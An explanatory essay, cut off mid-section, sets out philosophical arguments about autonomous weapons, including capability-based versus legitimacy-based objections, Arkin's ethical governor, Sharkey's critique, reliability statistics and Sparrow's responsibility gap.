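# Capability-based and legitimacy-based arguments for keeping humans in lethal decisions

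## The question and the two kinds of argument

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Philosophers have argued over such weapons since the 2000s, and governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014. Those who want a person to keep the decision to kill mostly give one of two reasons: that machines would kill the wrong people, or that a machine should not choose whom to kill even if it chose better than any soldier. As long as machines choose targets badly, both reasons support the same rule, so its supporters have little cause to say which one they rely on.

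Suppose a drone circles above a road behind the front, where three soldiers are loading rockets onto a truck. An operator some kilometres away studies the picture, sees no civilians nearby and approves the strike. The missile kills the three soldiers and harms nobody else. Now suppose the scene is the same but there is no operator. An hour earlier, a commander switched the drone on and set it to patrol twenty kilometres of road and attack any vehicle that looked like a rocket launcher. The drone finds the truck and fires, killing the same three soldiers at the same moment.

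What, if anything, is wrong with the second attack? Someone who distrusts the software will say that the commander got lucky, and that on another day the truck would have belonged to a farmer. Someone else will accept that the software works but object that no person ever looked at these three men and decided that they should die. A third person could answer that nothing is wrong, since the targets were lawful and no bystander was harmed.

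### Weapons, loops and the laws of war

The second drone works as autonomous weapons generally do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes the sequence in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and the weapon fires when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the outline of a type of military vehicle. This does not require artificial intelligence. Mines, the close-in guns that shoot down missiles about to hit a ship, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target) all count as autonomous weapons under this description. A drone that steers itself towards a target that a person has picked does not count as one.

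A human always decides to launch the attack, so the ICRC resists the common description of such a weapon as "deciding" anything. But the commander in the example decided only to release the drone over a stretch of road. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know whom or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. The dispute is about the fact that no human chooses the particular target.

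The first attack had a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a crew can with a ship's close-in gun. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), sorted robotic weapons this way and added a third class with no human involvement. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) gives much the same definitions. People disagree about where autonomy begins. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop quoted in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons whose operators can override them. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous only where the supervision was so limited that it made no practical difference.

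Inspecting the hardware does not always settle whether a weapon is autonomous, either. The American arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, reports that the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every engagement. Whether the Altius is an autonomous weapon depends partly on how its owner runs it.

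Two duties in the laws of war (also called international humanitarian law) come up throughout the debate. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. How hard that is depends on the target. In an ICRC example, a weapon that searches for the sonar signature of one type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. But a weapon that searches for utility trucks because enemy soldiers drive them may well hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks. Distinction is even harder when the targets are people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look the same to a sensor as one about to raise a rifle to fire, and a machine trained to recognise rifles may not detect that the children carrying them have been forced to do so.

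Proportionality is the legal duty not to attack when expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. As Amanda Sharkey recounts in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the roboticist Noel Sharkey divides the problem into an easy part and a hard part. If an enemy position lies near a school, the easy part is choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children, which software could conceivably do. The hard part is judging whether the advantage justifies attacking near the school at all.

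### Two arguments for one rule

A capability-based argument is an argument that a machine must not make a decision because it would make it badly, for example by hitting the wrong people. Applied to killing in war, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody should hand the decision to kill to something that would break the laws of war more often than a competent and conscientious soldier.
2. Autonomous weapons would break those laws more often, because they confuse civilians with combatants and cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
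3. So nobody should hand the decision to kill to autonomous weapons.

Few people on any side dispute the first premise. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, observes that nobody is proposing to field weapons that fail the legal requirements, and concludes that the failure gives only a "contingent reason" for a ban. The argument therefore depends on whether the second premise is true. That premise is a factual claim about machines, and engineers are working to make it false.

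A legitimacy-based argument is an argument that a machine must not make a decision even if it would make it well, because of accountability, dignity, consent or rightful authority. Its general shape is this:

1. A decision to kill is legitimate only if some further condition holds, over and above its being correct.
2. When a machine chooses the target, that condition fails, however accurate the machine.
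3. So a machine must not choose the target, however accurate it is.

Different authors propose different conditions. Some say a person must be able to answer for the death, since otherwise there is a responsibility gap, where a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Others say that whoever kills must be able to recognise the target as a human being, or that soldiers and citizens must have consented to being exposed to such decisions. The dispute over these arguments is mostly about the first premise. An opponent can accept every fact about the machine and still deny that a lawful and accurate killing needs anything more.

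Philosophers more often divide the objections into deontological ones, which appeal to duties that hold whatever the results, and consequentialist ones, which appeal to results. That division doesn't match the one used here. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini count the objection that the weapons can't obey the laws of war as deontological, along with accountability and dignity, presumably because breaking the law is a failure of duty. Sharkey puts that objection in a separate class because it concerns what the weapons *can* do, while the others concern what they *should* do. Her division is more useful for anyone who wants to know what happens to these objections as machines improve.

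### The perfect-machine test

The two kinds of argument can be told apart by whether an objection still holds if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the best human. This is the perfect-machine test. In the road example, if the attack happened a thousand times, the best operator in the army might hit the wrong truck five times and the drone once. The test is whether the objection to using the drone would still hold. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins use a demanding version of this test in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They count an objection as deontological only if it would apply even to autonomous weapons that achieved a just cause with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops. They set aside technical worries because those would no longer apply once the technology was good enough.

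In 2012, Human Rights Watch argued that soldiers have to understand the intentions behind a person's behaviour to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, and that a robot could not do this. The objection is capability-based because it would no longer apply to a machine that could do so more reliably than the best soldier.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, in a 2012 passage that Lim quotes, holds that a human must review any automated process before it starts to use lethal force, "however good it might be". This duty would remain even if the machine were perfect. Asaro also gives a capability-based reason in the same passage, that machines will not match human performance for some time, but he treats it as less important. Many authors make both kinds of argument, so the test has to be applied to each argument separately, not to an author or a campaign as a whole.

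The test is for classifying arguments, and does not measure how good they are. Lim agrees that arguments like Asaro's do not depend on the state of technology, but thinks they fail anyway. A capability-based argument could also hold permanently. Sharkey doubts that machines will ever be able to obey the laws of war, since in her view they would first have to become moral agents with real concern for people. If she is right, the perfect machine will never exist and the argument will always apply. Lim replies that it is usually a mistake to bet against technology, and cites chess and Go. The reply is weaker than it sounds, because Lim's own claim is about domains with clearly specified rules, and a town under fire is not one. Still, the claim that machines will never be capable enough is a forecast, and a policy that depends on it is at risk if the forecast is wrong.

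The test is harder to apply to proportionality than to distinction. An investigator can often establish afterwards whether the person killed was a combatant, and so count mistakes, but nobody has a comparable way to establish that a strike near a school was "excessive". One could score the machine against the verdicts of experienced commanders, in which case a better machine is at least conceivable. Or one could say that no correct answer exists apart from the judgement of a person who will answer for it. Someone who says this has moved, perhaps without noticing, from a capability-based argument to a claim about who has the standing to judge. The ICRC says both that nobody can reduce these assessments to formulae and that humans must make them and remain accountable for them.

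### The expiry condition

Many objections that survive the perfect-machine test could still be undone by technical progress. The test assumes only that the machine makes fewer mistakes, and an objection may depend on something else that machines lack but could gain.

Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers give up their right not to be killed only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. A machine cannot, they say, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. They accept that a drone with this understanding, though not one that was merely more accurate, would overcome their objection, since they say that soldiers cede the right to agents who can reason morally and not to humans as such. Lim finds that arguments from dignity depend on capacities in a similar way. The bare claim that death by machine is disrespectful assumes what it should prove,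 and defenders who give a reason tend to name a capacity, such as emotion, that people have and machines do not. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that nearly every critique centers on the complaint that the weapons are not human.

Other arguments survive the test because they depend on law. The ICRC reads the existing laws of war as placing the duty to judge an attack on human commanders and combatants, who cannot delegate it to a machine process. Greater machine accuracy would not change that reading, but states can rewrite the laws. In November 2026 the 128 states at a United Nations conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The instrument could entrench or loosen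 the human duty. Anyone who would still object to machines making lethal decisions after the duty was loosened needs a reason that does not depend on current law.

So a second question about every argument is what change in machines, law or institutions would end its force. That change is the argument's expiry condition. The claim about frightened civilians would expire if a machine could read intentions at least as well as a good soldier. The argument from Skerker and colleagues would expire if a machine could grasp what a life is worth, and the argument from existing law would expire if the treaty were amended. Expiry differs from refutation because an expired argument was good when people first made it.

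Some expiry conditions are easier to verify than others. Armies can measure error rates, though a good result on a test range proves less than it seems to, because an enemy will try to hack and deceive the weapon. There is no agreed test for whether a machine understands the value of a life, and people could disagree for decades over whether that condition had been met. A condition can also be met in one place and not in another. Militaries already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present, so the argument from distinction has little force at sea but a great deal in a city.

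A few arguments may have no expiry condition. If Asaro's duty rests only on the principle that a human must make the decision to take a human life, then no invention or treaty can end it. But it also gives people who do not already accept the principle little reason to do so. Adding a reason, such as a capacity that machines lack or the need for a person whom a court could punish, makes the argument more persuasive, but the argument is then weakened if that reason stops holding.

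Arguments about arms races, escalation and proliferation belong to neither kind, because they concern what happens among states and armed groups once the weapons spread. These arguments can grow stronger as the weapons improve, since a cheap and reliable weapon attracts more buyers and lets a government start a war at less risk to its own soldiers.

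## Ronald Arkin's case that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

The capability-based argument depends on the claim that autonomous weapons would break the laws of war more often than a conscientious soldier. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, spent the late 2000s trying to make that claim false. His laboratory used US Army funding to design software that would keep an armed robot within those laws, and he argued that such a robot could one day obey them better than people do.

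### The ethical governor

The best-known part of the design is the "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Its name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. The governor does not look for targets. It receives a proposed attack and puts it through a series of checks:

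1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks how sure the robot is about the target. The perception software gives each target a category, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, which must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some encode the laws of war and stay the same on every mission. Others encode the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire in a particular operation. If the attack breaks a single prohibition, the governor blocks it.
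4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds its fire even if nothing forbids the attack.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the remaining harm is too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

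Arkin's team tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was passing between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi standing nearby. The governor rejected every release point that would damage either building and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

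The program used a table to decide whether those deaths were acceptable. The table marked each combination of five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm as permitted or forbidden. The researchers had filled it with hypothetical values, so a person still had to decide how many bystander deaths were acceptable in an attack on a small convoy, and the software applied that decision. The researchers also assumed in the simulation that the drone could tell soldiers from civilians, which critics doubt.

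### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives several reasons why a robot might do better than a soldier. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure what it is looking at. It feels no fear or anger, and it need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this tendency probably contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also carry better sensors, combine information faster and report soldiers who break the rules. Arkin expects robots to behave better than people, though not perfectly, and he thinks people behave badly enough to make that a realistic goal.

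His main evidence is an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. It was the first of these surveys to include marines and to ask about ethical conduct, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. In Arkin's summary, about 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it was not necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines said that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought it right to treat every noncombatant as an insurgent. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

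Other accounts of the survey differ a little. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) write in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* that 44% of soldiers would report such a killing, while Arkin's figure implies 55%. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official maintained that the troops with troubling attitudes had not acted on them. This claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted to mistreating people or their property.

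The survey shows that soldiers fall well short of the rules, but it recorded troops' own accounts of their attitudes and of mostly lesser misconduct. To compare soldiers with robots, Arkin needs to know how often soldiers kill people they have no right to kill, and the survey does not measure that.

The human baseline can also improve. After the 2006 survey, and another with similar results in 2007, a commander in Iraq ordered ethics training for his troops. Officers led their soldiers in 60- to 90-minute discussions of clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers of one brigade before the training and 421 afterwards. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes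 during the deployment may explain part of the improvement. Still, if an hour or so of discussion can do this much, robots would need to outperform soldiers who have had such training, not just the soldiers of 2006.

Not all human errors come from fear or anger, either. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. He gave permission to fire, his men hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. But a calm robot that received only those reports could have made the same mistake.

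### From permission to duty

Suppose that Arkin's hope comes true, and a robot breaks the laws of war less often than the best soldiers. Anyone whose only objection was error must then permit the robot. A further premise, about what commanders owe to the people around a target, turns the permission into a duty:

1. If two weapons would achieve the same lawful aim, a commander should use the one that wrongly kills fewer people, unless there is some other objection to it.
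2. The autonomous weapon would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers would.
3. There is no other objection to the autonomous weapon.
4. So the commander should use the autonomous weapon.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin writes cautiously that there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use robots that could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He compares them to precision-guided bombs, which Human Rights Watch had said armies were morally obliged to use in cities. Arkin finds it contradictory that the same organisation wanted to ban autonomous weapons before research had settled whether they would protect civilians better. The comparison works well against critics who care only about error. But a person still picks the target of a guided bomb, so someone with a legitimacy-based objection can consistently demand guided bombs and reject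 autonomous weapons.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser gives the duty its strongest form in a 2010 paper on remotely piloted drones, where he starts from the soldier's safety. His principle of unnecessary risk is that anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must avoid exposing that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes the principle in full. Strawser concludes that armies fighting for a just cause are obliged to use drones when drones can do the job. The principle is powerful because it puts the burden on anyone who wants to keep a soldier in danger to show what the danger achieves.

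*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on the same principle. However, a drone operator already sits far from the battle, so replacing the operator with software saves few soldiers' lives. The principle is stronger for infantry clearing a building, or for drone crews who must work close to the front. It also makes an exception when the safer means would violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. Someone who believes that justice forbids machines to choose whom to kill can therefore accept Strawser's principle and deny that it ever requires an autonomous weapon.

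The duty also assumes that the attack would happen anyway. Olsthoorn grants that a drone may kill fewer civilians than a crewed aircraft on the same mission, but notes that governments can also use drones where crewed aircraft are not an option, such as for targeted killings in Pakistan or Yemen. The alternative there may have been no attack, and compared with that, the drone kills more civilians.

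A lower death toll may also hide a change in who dies. Suppose an operation would kill fifty soldiers and ten civilians if infantry carried it out, but twenty civilians and no soldiers if robots did. The robots would save forty lives overall but double the number of civilian deaths. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) say the crucial moral question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, and they think some autonomous weapons will do so. Strawser's principle would not settle this case, because it concerns the risk to soldiers and leaves the risk to civilians to its clause about justice.

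### Noel Sharkey's objections

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that Arkin's whole case rested on technology nobody had built. He pointed out that the governor relies entirely on other systems to identify what is in front of the robot, and by itself cannot distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Sharkey thought better sensors would not be enough, because nobody had a definition of a civilian that could be programmed. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, and soldiers fill the gap with common sense. Sharkey suspected that human-level common sense on the battlefield might be impossible to compute. He cited the Israeli Harpy, a drone that dives onto enemy radars, as an example of the limits of existing weapons. It can recognise a hostile radar signal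 but cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin's design includes a number called "guilt", which goes up whenever the robot appears to have broken a rule. Once it passes a set limit, the robot is no longer allowed to fire. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and says that a neutral name such as "weapons disabler" would mislead fewer people. It is fair to complain that the word might mislead a politician or a general, but this does not show that the mechanism would fail to protect civilians, since a mechanism can work without understanding what it does.

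Sharkey replies that the bad behaviour by soldiers reported in the Iraq survey does not show that robots would behave better, and that armies should spend the money on ethics training and holding soldiers to account. The results of the training in Iraq support him on this point.

Arkin concedes much of this. He describes his prototype as "baby-steps", and the problems he lists as unsolved include telling combatants from civilians and recognising people who can no longer fight. But he sees no fundamental scientific barrier, and he argues that a robot would need only enough of a person's moral faculties to handle a narrow kind of situation. He calls this "bounded morality". He wants armies to introduce such robots gradually, alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards.

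This reply makes the engineering easier but makes his evidence less relevant. Arkin expects the robots to be useful in wars between states, but not soon in counterinsurgencies, where fighters hide among civilians. The soldiers in his survey, whose conduct alarmed him, were fighting a counterinsurgency.

### What "reliable enough" would have to mean

Both men discuss whether machines can match soldiers, but a single accuracy figure cannot settle that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone watches 10,000 trucks, of which 100 are military, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will identify 99 of the military trucks but also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilian trucks for military ones, so half of the trucks it attacks will be civilian. Requiring more certainty before an attack would reduce these errors but let more military trucks pass. People have to decide how many missed targets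 are worth one spared civilian before anyone can call the drone reliable.

A good average score can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Soldiers rarely surrender to a drone, so a weapon could score very well overall and still fail nearly every time someone surrenders. Testers would have to measure that failure separately. For proportionality, they would have no agreed right answers to score the weapon against, only the judgments of commanders, who may disagree with each other.

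An enemy will also study the weapon and try to fool it. Fighters might park rocket launchers under the markings of an aid agency, or trick a drone into attacking a civilian convoy. The error rate therefore depends partly on what the enemy has learned, and it can rise after testing ends. Smoke, snow or an unfamiliar type of vehicle can also cause errors. The governor's certainty threshold would catch such errors only if the perception software gave lower certainty scores to unfamiliar inputs, and software sometimes gives high scores to wrong identifications.

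Machines' errors also cluster differently from soldiers', because a thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake. Such correlated failures can make a weapon that is safer on average much more dangerous in the worst case. In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 attacks, each attack has a 2% chance of wrongly killing one civilian when soldiers choose the targets, and one soldier's error does not make another's more likely. When drones choose, the chance is usually 0.5%. But in one campaign out of a hundred, a hidden fault makes half of all attacks kill a civilian, perhaps because an update has led every drone to classify a common type of bus as a troop carrier.

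| Invented numbers, for a campaign of 1,000 attacks | Soldiers | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful deaths in an ordinary campaign | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of a shared fault | none | 1 in 100 |
| Expected wrongful deaths if the fault appears | – | 500 |
| Average over many campaigns | 20 | about 10 |

The drones' average is (0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 500), or 9.95 deaths, about half the soldiers' average. But one drone campaign in a hundred kills around 500 civilians, while fewer than one in ten thousand of the soldiers' campaigns would cause even 40 wrongful deaths.

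Someone who chooses the soldiers based on these numbers is still making a capability-based argument, because the objection is about how the machine fails and would disappear if engineers could rule out the shared fault. The perfect-machine test's standard of "fewer mistakes than the best human" therefore has to cover the worst case as well as the average.

A shared fault is difficult to rule out by testing. If the fault appears only in snow, a thousand flights over a desert range will not expose it. To be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one campaign in a hundred, a tester would need to observe about 300 independent campaigns, under realistically varied conditions, without seeing it once. American rules require tests before an army fields an autonomous weapon. Those tests can reduce the uncertainty, but hardly to that degree.

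The example makes soldiers look better than they are, however, because their errors are correlated too. A whole unit can receive the same unclear order or want revenge for the same dead friend. Drones also have some advantages. A commander can release a few at a time and ground all of them after the first bad report, and one repair then corrects every copy. These measures work only if someone notices the error quickly, which is harder when no person was watching the attack.

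### Machine perception and shared errors in 2026

Sharkey's doubts about machine vision still had some support in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers*, published that July, tested six leading models on 85 problems such as counting faces, separate regions or tangled loops in a picture. The best model solved 10.6% of them, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. One model that did well in tests of reasoning and coding solved only 3.5%. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the measured gap is probably out of date. The exam also tested general-purpose models, and a targeting system trained on one sensor and a few types of vehicle could do much better within those limits. The exam didn't compare a machine with a soldier looking at the same battlefield.

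An army that buys software from several companies may still end up with shared faults. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of simple everyday reasoning, found that different language models tended to fail on the same questions, even when the failures looked like quirks of one model. If targeting systems behave similarly, a mixed fleet would be less diverse than it appears. The human errors in the study were not random either, since people who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again.

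Arkin's narrow claim is therefore better supported than his broad one. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a contribution to a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) agrees that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war better than people do, and cites the guns that protect ships from missiles as highly reliable within a narrow range of tasks. Conroy worries less about whether the technology is possible than about whether armies will pay for the controls it needs. Even Ramos, who opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He argues that a child crouching by a city street could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and that more data will not give a machine the judgement to tell which.

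## Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could be held responsible

Arkin expected his robots to kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do, but he did not expect them to eliminate such killings. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible for the wrongful deaths that remained. He answered that nobody would be if the weapons were autonomous enough, and that armies should therefore not use them. Simpson and Müller reject this argument but call it the most important one against such weapons. Andreas Matthias had named the problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn.

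Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine identifies them correctly and attacks anyway, either because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or to frighten the soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the machine does it.

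### The argument step by step

1. An army fights justly only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills someone wrongly, the only candidates are the people who programmed it, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself.
3. It is not fair to hold the programmers responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what the machine chose.
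4. It is not fair to hold the officer responsible, because the officer's order did not determine whom the machine attacked.
5. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible, and an army that uses such weapons does not fight justly.

The steps of the argument are easier to judge with a more ordinary killing. Suppose the drone from the first example, patrolling its twenty kilometres of road, finds a farmer with irrigation pipes on the back of his truck. It misidentifies the truck as a rocket launcher and kills the farmer.

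Sparrow supports the first premise by arguing that killing people when nobody takes responsibility for it treats them like vermin, and that the farmer's widow is entitled to know who is responsible for his death and what their reasons were. He also argues that if courts could never identify a culprit, they could not prosecute war crimes, and armies would behave worse. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

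The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, for instance if they never trained the software on farm vehicles. But if they warned the army that the drone sometimes mistakes pipes for launch tubes, the army took on the risk by using it anyway. Sparrow adds that a machine that learns from experience may make choices its programmers never foresaw. He compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

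Armies prefer to hold the officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He rejects it for machines that really choose their own targets, because the officer would be punished for a decision outside their control. He doesn't say where one kind ends and the other begins, and he admits that the difference "must remain somewhat mysterious".

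An army could scrap the drone, but Sparrow thinks that would not punish it, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person. Destroying it would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve little. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, takes the idea of punishing machines more seriously.

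Sparrow compares highly autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. The patrol drone is far less autonomous. It matches shapes to a target profile, so by Sparrow's account it resembles artillery, and the officer is responsible for the farmer's death. Sparrow says the same of the weapons that existed in 2007. The Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) goes further and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us".

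The original argument therefore applies to few weapons, if any, but a weaker version applies to many more. An officer may not understand how machine-learning software classifies trucks, and may have had good reason to trust it. The limits on what the officer could have known then make it doubtful that the officer is to blame, even if the machine has no will of its own.

### Tolerated errors

Simpson and Müller begin by denying that child soldiers create a responsibility gap. When children in the Lord's Resistance Army killed people in Uganda, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible, because they had armed the children and knew what was likely to follow. Giving a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it is negligent, like letting a learner drive alone. This is a good reply when an army releases a weapon that isn't fit for the task. It applies less well to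 a weapon that has passed every test and makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

For such weapons, they draw on an example from engineering. A bridge has a required level of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses, the engineer is to blame for putting too much sand in the concrete, or a driver is to blame for taking a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five tons. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

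Regulators, engineers and commanders would divide responsibility for a weapon in much the same way. Suppose the regulator permits a drone that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants. If the drone does worse because its makers built it badly, they are to blame for the farmer's death. If the commander sent it somewhere its instructions ruled out, the commander is to blame. If everyone did their job and the farmer's death fell within the permitted rate, nobody is to blame. The state might still owe his family compensation, as a drug company may owe it to a patient who suffers a known side effect of a worthwhile drug.

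Nobody can tell from one death whether a weapon met its standard, just as nobody can tell from one patient's hallucinations whether a malaria drug is safe enough. The widow would need the army's records of all the drone's attacks to find out whether anyone was at fault.

So Simpson and Müller close most of the gap and argue that the rest is morally acceptable. Their defence depends on how the risk is spread, which they illustrate with policies that would protect 20 million people from a danger. The first three rows below come from an example by the philosopher James Lenman.

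| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most at the expense of some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | none for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

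The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it is objectionable because it makes a million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted. The fourth makes everyone safer than before, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the fourth policy. Soldiers on the side that owns the weapons face no risk, and enemy civilians face less than they would from an all-human army. Simpson and Müller require that the risk to those civilians fall, and that it be as low as the technology allows. The first requirement would forbid the operation described in the last section, where robots spared fifty soldiers but doubled the civilian deaths.

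The comparison with bridges is weaker when it comes to who sets the standard. Drivers use the bridge by choice, and the official who inspects it usually works for a government that answers to them. The farmer's enemy decides what risk of death to him is tolerable. Simpson and Müller reply that he still benefits if the alternative is a more dangerous army. But that benefit does not give him or his family any way to challenge the standard or make those who chose it explain themselves.

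### Commanders who knowingly take a risk

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility along the whole chain of command. Armies already divide it among people at different levels, whose orders limit what those below them can do. In the farmer's case, one official bought the drone, a general approved its use on roads with civilian traffic, and an officer chose the road and the hour. Each may carry part of the responsibility. This is closer to how armies work than Sparrow's search for a single culprit, but each person's share can become very small. If forty people each made a slightly optimistic judgement, their combined fault may not be proportionate to a death.

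Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, focuses on the officer. He accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and defines control strictly. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in every relevantly similar situation, and it would occur in none of them without that order. By this definition, the officer did not control whether this farmer died, since in a similar situation the drone might have attacked another truck or none. But the officer did control whether anyone on that road faced the risk of attack.

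Himmelreich compares the officer to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that picks one at random. The killer is plainly responsible, even though he does not control which of them dies. Unlike the officer, the killer has evil intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a risky mission in which a ranger and the injured climber both die. The leader may have done nothing wrong but must still explain the decision, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable rather than blameworthy, and cites Susanne Burri in support. In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018), Burri rejects the wider idea that a targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a machine made it.

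However, the outcome that Himmelreich's officer controls is very broad. Himmelreich describes it as some targets being bombed or none, which covers everything that could happen once the drone is in the air, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether to launch. Sparrow never disputed that the officer answers for the launch, only that this makes the officer responsible for what the machine then chose to do.

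Still, an officer who launches a weapon without understanding its risks has already done something wrong. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, points out that the laws of war require commanders to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well, and do not require the weapon itself to have intentions. If nobody can reliably predict how a weapon will behave in a given setting, using it there is unlawful, and those who authorised it are culpable. If the weapon is predictable enough to use, its commander has knowingly accepted a risk and can explain why. Either way, there is someone to question. A responsibility gap remains, but it is narrower than Sparrow's. When a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon and a rare error kills a farmer, people can demand an explanation but cannot fairly blame anyone.

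### The wish to punish

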